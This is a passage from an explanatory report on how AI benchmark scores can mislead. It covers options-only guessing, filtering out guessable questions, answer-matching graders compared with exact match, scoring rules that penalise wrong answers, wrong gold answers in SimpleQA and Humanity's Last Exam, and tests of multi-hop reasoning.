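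Models that haven't been trained to look for these cues find fewer of them. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options without training it, it scored 23%, or 0.14 after correction for chance. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, prompted 27 models with the options alone and applied the same correction. Nearly all of the models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. So a trained classifier can learn more from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but models that were only prompted usually guessed less well from them.

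### GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro without the options

Chandak and colleagues also ran both tests without the options. The models wrote free-form answers, and another model compared each one with the gold answer, a method called answer matching.

Two of the researchers first went through all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and a sample of 800 from MMLU-Pro to find those that still made sense without the listed options. They judged whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, and kept 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. This selection favours questions with definite answers, often numbers, and removes many in law, psychology and history, so the results don't describe either benchmark as a whole.

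On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the 17 models, and the best model scored 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones would probably do better, so the 60% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The drop, however, compares the same models on the same questions.

Listed options can expose a wrong answer, as in the entropy question. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated the entropy change of the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. The correct answer is zero, because the question asks for the total change, including the surroundings. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model given the list would have evidence of a mistake. Chandak and colleagues found that when a model's answer matched none of the options, it often tried again or went through the options one by one.

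The ranking of the models changed too. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because companies tune these models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers. A buyer comparing two models of similar strength could therefore choose differently depending on whether the same questions come with answer options.

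### Filtering out the questions a model can guess

An obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on UA-JudgeExam, a set of 11,990 four-option questions. Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published the questions, with answers, for testing candidates for the country's appeal courts.

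One question asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". The two differ by one word in Ukrainian, but the phrase with "various" isn't legal language, so someone who knows the civil code can recognise the correct option without reading the question.

Ovcharov filtered the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Haiku saw only the answer options for each question, eight times in random orders, and Ovcharov deleted the question if Haiku was right at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to do so on less than one. The filter left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku's options-only accuracy was 0.204. This is below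 chance because the filter favours questions on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option.

GPT-5.6 then answered 0.515 of the remaining questions correctly with the question hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a third company, scored 0.493.

The filter found questions with real cues. On a sample of 200 deleted questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 from the options alone. The filter missed subtler cues that only stronger models pick up. Simple tricks don't explain the models' scores, since always choosing the longest option scored 0.278 on the full set. Searching for the options' wording in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws did worse than chance, so the models weren't just spotting quotations.

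The models may also have seen the exam during training, because it had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested this by hiding a wrong option and asking models to reproduce it word for word, which they could hardly do from knowledge of the law. Gemini nearly reproduced it in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the exam. But it was no better at picking the right answer on those questions than on others. Ovcharov did not have the best control, an equally strong model trained before the exam came out.

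Rewriting the wrong options didn't remove the cues either. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only accuracy on 197 questions fell from 0.386 to 0.168. This is far below chance, so the options still carry a cue, which now points away from the right answer and which a test-taker could learn to use.

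### Separating a habit from a real cue

A model can beat chance without reading the options if it favours the position where the correct answer appears most often. On the 8,128 questions, the correct answer is A 29.0% of the time, B 24.5%, C 24.1% and D 22.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, picked A on 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%.

To estimate the score a model would get from its position preference alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of its picks at each position by the share of correct answers there, and added the results. For Llama, the sum is 0.92 × 0.290 for A, plus 0.07 × 0.241 for C and 0.01 × 0.223 for D, or about 0.29. Position preference therefore accounts for almost all of Llama's score. GPT-5.6 spread its picks evenly, so the same calculation gives only 0.250.

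| Model | Options-only accuracy | Expected from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

Ovcharov tested eighteen models besides Haiku, and fourteen of them had an excess of 0.031 or less.

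A second check doesn't require estimating how often a model tends to pick each letter. Ovcharov took 400 questions and placed the correct option at A, then B, then C, then D. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the answer at A equals how often it picks A, and likewise for the other positions, so the four accuracies must add up to 1 however strongly it favors some letters. The total for GPT-5.6 was 2.009. The total for Amazon's Nova Pro was 1.085, which is within the range chance would allow.

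Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored some answer positions, but it also did better than a position habit alone would explain. It was right 12.2% of the time when the answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Its accuracies across all positions summed to 1.427, while a position habit alone would give a sum of 1. Averaging over several option orders, the usual treatment for position habits, would hide this 53-point difference but wouldn't remove the cues in the wording.

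### Options that only point back to the question

Ovcharov gave the same test to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using 1,655 questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams. With the questions hidden, both models scored 0.228, slightly below chance. With the questions visible, GPT-5.6 scored 0.808 and Sonnet 0.642.

The difference lies in how the options are written. Each LEXam question lists several numbered legal statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii", none longer than 33 characters. Without the statements, "i and iii" contains no legal content for a model to recognise. The combinations could still give clues to the answer, for example if the statement that appears in most of the options tended to be true, but neither model gained from any such pattern.

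Ovcharov concludes from two benchmarks that the form of the options matters more than the subject, and the reason is clear enough. Many subjects don't suit options that combine numbered statements. A test-taker who has the question can also still rule out some combinations, so this format still requires choosing an answer rather than producing one.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

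Raman and colleagues measured how much options help when the question is visible, using 15 benchmarks and varying whether and when the options appeared. In one condition, the model saw the question and options together, reasoned step by step, and then chose. In another, it saw only the question and wrote a free-form answer. In the third, it reasoned about the question first and had to name a letter as soon as the options appeared.

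Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they answered without them. Some of this gain comes from lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues accounted for these by adding the expected gain from random guessing to each model's free-form score. If the test has four options per question, a model with a free-form score of 60% would have an adjusted score of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70%. Nearly every model still scored higher than its adjusted score when it could see the options while reasoning.

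The models may also have calculated an approximate answer and chosen the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model (one trained to write out its steps before answering) was right with options and wrong without them.

When the options appeared only after the reasoning, multiple-choice scores still predicted free-form performance well. This condition works only for models that can reply with a single letter. Reasoning models start reasoning again when they see the options, so the researchers could run it only on Qwen3, the one family whose reasoning they could switch off.

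Another experiment replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. The statement was true for a quarter of the four-option questions. Most models lost between 2 and 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model chose the new option in only 58% of the cases where that option was correct.

The 30-to-40-point gap probably overstates how much the options contribute, because a program marked the free-form answers and could reject some correct ones, for example if the model gave extra decimal places. The researchers also had to leave out questions that a program couldn't mark. But strict marking doesn't explain the losses in the experiment with the replaced option, where the model still only had to choose a letter.

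### When guessing from the options is a skill

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that a model's success without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. They gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

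The researchers then read the reasoning that models had written for 180 of the ARC questions. Some of it was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or tried to work out the missing question.

For example, the options might be Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. But it could also infer that the question is about recycling and choose the soda can because people recycle it, which takes knowledge the question was meant to test.

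When the models answered correctly and had guessed at the hidden question, their guess had the same meaning as the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they answered incorrectly, their guess matched the original's meaning in only 9% of cases on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

Models may have seen these widely copied questions in training, and a remembered question would look like a well-inferred one. Balepur and colleagues can't rule this out, though no guessed question matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning may also not show how it chose its answer. In their tests, GPT-5 could usually predict a model's choice from its reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice.

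*BenchMarker* turns this argument into a test. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the hidden question. A question counts as having a shortcut only if they pick the right option but guess the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, this criterion lowered the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, even though the trained classifier got much more from the options in MMLU-Pro.

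The toolkit also checks whether a question appears online and whether it breaks any of 19 rules educators use to write exam questions. It found 45% of the sampled MMLU questions and 24% of the sampled MMLU-Pro questions online. The ten tested models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others. Exposure during training could explain part of that gap, although the questions people copy may also be easier.

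The test gives benchmarks too much credit in one respect. A model that correctly reconstructs the question has shown some knowledge, but it used the options to do so, and a person who asks a chatbot about recycling doesn't supply four objects with the answer among them.

### What options-only accuracy can prove

If a model does well with the question hidden, a correct letter is weak evidence that it could have answered without the options. Its score with the question hidden is also a better baseline than random guessing. On Ovcharov's sample of 400 filtered questions, GPT-5.6 scored 0.524 from the options alone and 0.957 with the question, a gain of 0.433 out of a possible 0.476, or 91%. Nova Pro went from 0.255 to 0.578, or 43% of its possible gain. GPT-5.6 was much better than Nova Pro both at guessing from the options and at using the question.

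The same example shows why subtracting the options-only score from the full score is a mistake. It would leave GPT-5.6 with 0.433, as if the model couldn't have answered any of the questions it guessed from the options alone. A model that can pick an option by its wording may still work out the answer properly when it has the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. In *BenchMarker*, removing the questions flagged for shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, but removing questions with two or more writing errors changed it.

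A low options-only score doesn't show that a test's options give nothing away. Haiku's score of 0.204 did not predict how well GPT-5.6 could do on the same questions. Even if no model could guess from the options alone, the options could still help a model that sees the question, by letting it rule out a wrong calculation or giving it candidates to check. Measuring that help requires asking the same questions again without the options.

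## How short answers are marked right or wrong

Without answer options, a model has to produce its own answer, and a program can no longer mark it by comparing option letters. The program has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing as the gold answer. Suppose one question asks for the name of Barack Obama's younger daughter and another asks when she was born. The gold answers are "Sasha Obama" and "June 10, 2001".

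The table shows the marks that seven possible responses get under four rules. EM and token F1 work as they do in SQuAD. Substring match accepts a response if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. For answer matching, the table shows the mark a model should give if it follows Wei and colleagues' grading instructions for SimpleQA.

| Response | EM | Token F1 | Substring match | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
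| "Natasha Obama" (her formal first name) | 0 | 0.50 | wrong | correct |
| "Natasha Marian 'Sasha' Obama" | 0 | 0.67 | correct | correct |
| "Probably Sasha Obama, but I'm not certain" | 0 | 0.44 | correct | correct |
| "Sasha Obama or Malia Obama" | 0 | 0.57 | correct | wrong |
| "Malia Obama" (her older sister) | 0 | 0.50 | wrong | wrong |
| "10 June 2001" | 0 | 1.00 | wrong | correct |
| "June 10, 2011" | 0 | 0.67 | wrong | wrong |

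Exact match marks all seven responses wrong, although four are correct. Token F1 gives the formal name and the wrong sister the same score, 0.50, and a date that is ten years off scores as high as the full name. Substring match accepts the response that names both sisters, and it would also accept "not Sasha Obama".

Answer matching does best here, but only if the grading model treats Sasha as short for Natasha. The result also depends on the grader's instructions. Chandak and colleagues allowed a response to include other possible correct answers as long as it covered the gold answer, so a lenient grader might accept a response that names both sisters. They did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers.

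### How often exact match rejects a correct answer

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured these errors in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, using questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Two models each answered 90 questions, and people judged the 180 answers. They could not call 39 of the answers correct or incorrect, mostly because the model had refused to answer, which left 141.

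| Marked by | Correct answers accepted (of 115) | Wrong answers accepted (of 26) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 0 | 81.6% |
| Substring match | 96 | 2 | 69.5% |
| EM | 67 | 0 | 47.5% |

Exact match (EM) marked 42% of the correct answers wrong. Some were worded differently from the gold answer, and for others the gold answer was incomplete or partly wrong.

These errors can also lead to bad decisions about how to use a model. Feng and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its answers, then used the marks to choose between the stated confidence and adjusted versions of it. They compared these by Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the mark, where lower is better. For a correct answer with a stated confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72, the correct mark of 1 gives squared gaps of 0 and 0.08, so the stated confidence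 scores better. If EM wrongly marks the answer 0, the gaps become 1 and 0.52, and the adjusted confidence scores better.

On the 141 answers, the versions chosen with EM were 0.239 better than the stated confidence when EM did the marking, but 0.103 worse when people did. A system that gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 and 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss was 0.017, which could be chance.

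### Comparing answer matching with human marking

Simple percentage agreement is a poor way to compare two markers. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a marker who accepts everything will agree with a careful marker 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues used Scott's pi, which corrects for this:

- *P*ₒ = the share of responses on which the two markers agree
- *m* = the share of responses each marker accepts, averaged over the two
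- *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)², the agreement expected by chance
- pi = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the marker who accepts everything, *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745, and pi is −0.18. If two markers each accept 60 of 100 responses and agree on 90, *P*ₑ is 0.52 and pi is 0.79.

The first comparison used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because a program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Such a program marked one model's free-form answers to the hardest problems, and the researchers measured how well other ways of testing or marking the model agreed with its marks.

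| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Asking the model whether each option is true, one at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging the answer without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching the answer to the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching the answer to the gold answer | 0.98 |

Multiple-choice results differed from results without options mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Having the gold answer mattered far more than the size of the marking model. Qwen3 1.7B with the gold answer did better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 did without it. A marking model without the gold answer has to know or work out the solution, while one that has it only needs to recognise whether two answers are equivalent.

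No program can mark most answers in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two of the researchers marked about 800 responses for each test by hand, using web search and calculators. When larger DeepSeek and Llama models matched responses against the gold answer, they agreed with a human marker about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without the gold answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. Multiple choice did worse still. The methods ranked in the same order as on MATH. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models write shorter responses when they have no options to consider.

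These results apply only to the questions that the two researchers kept for making sense without answer options. DeepSeek V3 had already screened all 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and kept only about 5,500. Converting a multiple-choice test to answer matching will therefore probably require dropping or rewriting a large share of its questions.

The human markers also worked from the gold answer, so their agreement with the matchers shows only that both applied it in the same way. Feng and colleagues ran a stricter test on answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their markers saw no gold answers and looked up the facts themselves. Judged against these marks, answer matching with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. Substring match rejected 28% of correct answers, and exact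 match rejected 82%.

### HotpotQA scores when a model does the marking

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, replaced EM on four reading tests, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Eight models answered the questions with the relevant text supplied. EM marked the answers first, and Qwen 2.5 72B then reconsidered the ones EM had rejected. The results for five of the models on 1,124 HotpotQA questions, in percent, were:

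| Model | EM | Token F1 | Marked by Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8 | 32.2 | 75.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |

The marking method changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Qwen 2 72B scores slightly lower than the much smaller Qwen 2 7B by EM, but nine points higher when a model marks the answers. Mixtral moves from last place to third. The most likely reason is that some models answer in full sentences, which EM and token F1 penalise even when the facts are right.

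People marked 1,288 of the answers across the four tests. On average, their marks correlated at 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with token F1 and 0.85 with Qwen 2.5 72B. The model agreed well with people on numbers (0.90) and names (0.86) but poorly on occupations (0.35). For a question about what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, the gold answer is "actor". The model accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human marker rejected. Some of the large gains over EM may therefore come from the model's leniency. Only one person marked each answer, so a few of the disagreements could be human mistakes.

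Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, checked 100 marks that Gemma 2 27B gave to HotpotQA answers. The model's error rate was 4% for wrongly accepting an answer and 1% for wrongly rejecting one. On grade-school math problems, its rate of wrong acceptance was 15%, while GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers but had a wrong rejection rate of 10%. All of the math errors involved units, such as whether an answer needs a dollar sign.

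Goldie and colleagues found that different judges gave different scores but ranked the tested models in the same order. Their main experiment compared a model before and after extra training, on 1,500 HotpotQA questions. Its score clearly improved on both measures, from 66.7% to 74.7% when a model marked the answers and from 57.7% to 67.8% by token F1. Scores on one measure can't be compared with scores on the other.

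### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Exact match (EM) gives "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. SimpleQA instead grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the gold answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it adds a wrong name, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

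A ChatGPT model grades the answers in SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. In a separate check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of them were right.

The benchmark's main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This is again a harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

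F-score = 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Here *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. A model that attempts everything and gets 30% right scores 30%, and so does a model that gets only 19% right overall but is right on 80% of the questions it attempts.

The F-score still rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing if it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is lower for most models. Attempting a question adds one to the F-score's denominator, and a correct answer adds two to its numerator. On a large test, guessing therefore raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than about half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

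Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an unattempted question, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if confidence is above 50% when the penalty is one point, or above 90% when it is nine points.

The choice can reverse a comparison. The first four columns below give the percentages that Haas and colleagues report for SimpleQA Verified, their revised version of the test. The last two show the results of applying the penalties to those percentages.

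| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −337.1 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 | −342.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 | −529.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −127.5 |

GPT-4o beats Claude Opus 4 by F-score, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Opus scores well above GPT-4o, and once the penalty passes about 1.3, Opus beats all three other models. With a very high penalty, though, a model that refused every question would beat all four with a score of 0. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it, so a benchmark can't set one penalty that suits every use.

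Haas and colleagues also changed the grading instructions. They ran the original grader ten times on each response and read the responses whose grades varied most. Many were approximate numbers. For example, the gold answer to a SimpleQA question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 incorrect. The revised gold answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

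The revised instructions also tell the grader to mark a response as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without settling on one. The original instructions counted such a response as incorrect. It earns no credit either way, but if the score penalizes incorrect answers, the new rule makes listing guesses as safe as saying "I don't know".

### Wrong and disputed gold answers

Better matching can't help when the gold answer is wrong. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions for human marking, 50 from each of their four tests, and had to drop 39 because the gold answer was incorrect. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in the ChatGPT and GPT-4 collection were factually right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. Some of the gold answers were out of date. SimpleQA's question writers tried to avoid this by asking, for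 example, who a television character's partner was in a particular season.

One remedy is to let the grader look things up. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts any answer matching the gold answer and checks the rest against Wikipedia passages, which it finds by searching with the question alone. It rejected about 8% of correct answers, compared with 20% for ordinary answer matching, but it also accepted more wrong ones, about 7% compared with 3%.

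Faulty questions in MMLU can change which model ranks first. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) compares models on all the questions its reviewers checked and on only the sound ones. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when the faulty questions were left out. This is an extreme case, because virology is one of the five subjects with the most errors.

Disputed answers are much more common in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions collected from experts (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had people and AI tools check the chemistry and biology questions. It found that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*,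 the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully. Published papers can also be wrong, so the 29% is better read as the share of answers in dispute. A separate expert review of a health-focused subset disputed 18% or 25% of the answers, depending on how it counted the experts' disagreements.

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong gold answers because their builders often keep the questions that models get wrong. Suppose experts write 100 questions, and five have wrong gold answers. A model answers 80% of the 95 sound questions correctly, so it fails 19 of them. It also fails the five faulty ones, because its answers don't match the gold answers. If the builders keep only the 24 questions the model failed, 21% of the finished test is faulty, up from 5%.

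Wei and colleagues found real faults in about 3% of a random sample of SimpleQA questions. Haas and colleagues first narrowed the set, partly by keeping questions that leading models failed, and then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 (12%) because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. Stricter checking probably explains some of the difference, but keeping questions that models failed could also have raised the share with faults.

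FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of vetted questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a verified and revised version of the test, with the questions still in dispute in a separate set for others to resolve. Scores on these versions cannot be compared directly with scores on the original.

### The ceiling on a score

If a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong, a system that always gives the true answer can score at most 1 − *e*. For SimpleQA, where *e* is 3%, the maximum score is 97%. If all the disputed answers in the chemistry and biology part of Humanity's Last Exam are wrong, the maximum is 71%, or between 67% and 75% with the margin of error.

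Wrong gold answers also lower the scores of weaker systems:

score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + *g* × *e*

In this formula, *a* is the system's accuracy on the sound questions, and *g* is the share of faulty questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If *e* is 29% and *g* is zero, a system that scores 40% answered 56% of the sound questions correctly, and two systems that are ten points apart on the sound questions score about seven points apart on the whole test.

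A system that scores above the ceiling implied by an audit of the gold answers may have seen the answer key in training or made the same mistakes as the question writers. The audit may also have overcounted the errors. A high score can also limit how many gold answers could be wrong. The best models score about 94% on GPQA Diamond, so no more than about 6% of its gold answers can be wrong unless the models reproduce some of those errors.

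Marking errors further lower the highest score a system can get. Feng and colleagues had people mark 141 answers, and exact match (EM) rejected 42% of the answers those people marked correct. A system that worded its answers similarly would have scored about 58% even if it were always right.

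## What a correct final answer shows about the reasoning behind it

Careful marking against a sound answer key can establish that a response is right, but not how the model reached it. Suppose a question asks how many years after the first Moon landing the Berlin Wall fell. The model has to recall two dates, 1969 and 1989, and subtract. The steps and the answer can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations.

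| Steps | Final answer | Mark for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 and 1989, so 20 years | 20 | correct |
| 1968 and 1988, so 20 years | 20 | correct |
| 1969 and 1989, so 20 years | 1989 (copied from the wrong line) | wrong |
| 1968 and 1989, so 21 years | 21 | wrong |

If a question asks how many years passed between the 1969 Moon landing and an event in 1989, a solver who puts both dates a year too early gets the same mark as one who has everything right. Subtraction cancels the shared error: (1989 − 1) − (1969 − 1) is still 20. A solver who does all the work correctly but copies the wrong number also gets the same mark as one who doesn't know when people landed on the Moon.

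Comparison questions allow even larger errors. One HotpotQA question asks whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Their births are 74 years apart, so a model can get either date wrong by decades and still choose the right person.

### Asking for each part separately

One way to check the steps is to ask a separate question about each one. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) did this with 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*. A trained model split each question in two, and simple rules picked out the bridge entity as the answer to the first part. A person then corrected the results and dropped any question that didn't need two steps.

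One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*, and one system correctly answered 1999. When the researchers asked it only which film fits the description, it replied *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film that appears in a distractor paragraph. The system may have found 1999 by looking near the band's name.

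The table gives the results for three leading systems of the time, as percentages of the 1,000 questions, marked by exact match (EM).

| Outcome | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question right, both parts right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Whole question right, at least one part wrong | 35.1 | 31.8 | 26.5 |
| Whole question wrong, both parts right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Whole question wrong, at least one part wrong | 37.0 | 33.9 | 43.2 |

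DFGN answered at least one part incorrectly in 60.4% of the questions it got right as a whole, and the other two systems did so in about 50%.

Those rates probably overstate how often the systems skipped a step. EM rejects some correct replies, and the rates fall to between 38% and 49% if close matches also count. A system can also get a part wrong because of its wording. The second part always has the same answer as the whole question, yet on 17.2% of the questions DFGN got the whole question right and the second part wrong. The clearest sign of a skipped step is the Guns N' Roses pattern, where the system answers the whole question and the second part correctly but misses the first. By EM, that pattern accounts for 30% to 34% of each system's correct answers.

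These systems are from 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still in use. *Omanic* (2026), a multi-hop test built for step-by-step evaluation, checks for gaps in a question's chain of facts and for ways to reach the answer without the intermediate steps.

### Knowing the parts and missing the whole

Tang and colleagues' systems also failed on 3% to 5% of whole questions after getting both parts right. Press and colleagues documented this failure in 2022 as the "compositionality gap". According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), they tested the GPT-3 family on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The 2025 paper also reports the gap in newer models, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

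The size of the gap is hard to compare across papers because they define it differently. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines it as the proportion of examples in which the model gets both steps right and the combination wrong. DFGN did this on 4.9% of all 1,000 questions, which is 17.6% of the questions on which it got both parts right. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes the gap as the drop in accuracy from single questions to multi-step ones, which would give a third number.

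Small models can still have a large gap between knowing individual facts and combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 chains of facts, one of which leads from Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. The models knew every individual fact, apart from one that a Llama model missed, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. Rewording the combined questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14, so the exact counts mean little with only 20 chains. In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that in up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts of a question correctly but got the combined question wrong.

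*Composition Collapse* objects that the gap mixes two problems, being unable to combine facts and not knowing them reliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts on 90% of attempts, with every attempt independent, and never combines them incorrectly. Even after passing a check on both facts, it will fail the combined question 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because it has to recall both again. The paper's remedy is to ask for each fact in several wordings first, and to test the combination only if the replies are consistent.

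### Combining facts without writing out the steps

Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model has to answer immediately, it must do any combining of facts internally, where nobody can read the steps.

Shortcuts make this hard to test. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, a model could recall 1984, then Los Angeles, and answer "the United States". It could also give that answer because Johansson is American. SOCRATES, a 2024 test that *Composition Collapse* cites, is designed to exclude questions with shortcuts like this. Other tests include them. One of the 20 chains above goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model probably doesn't need France to get from the tower to Paris.

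Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts, since no model can have seen those facts together before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked them two-step questions about those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. Models therefore seem to use facts learned in extra training differently from facts learned in their original training, so a test on invented facts may underrate what they can do with real ones.

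Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combined real facts in unlikely ways. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The solver needs to know that the atomic number is 43, then who won in 1943. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

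| Model, answering at once | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

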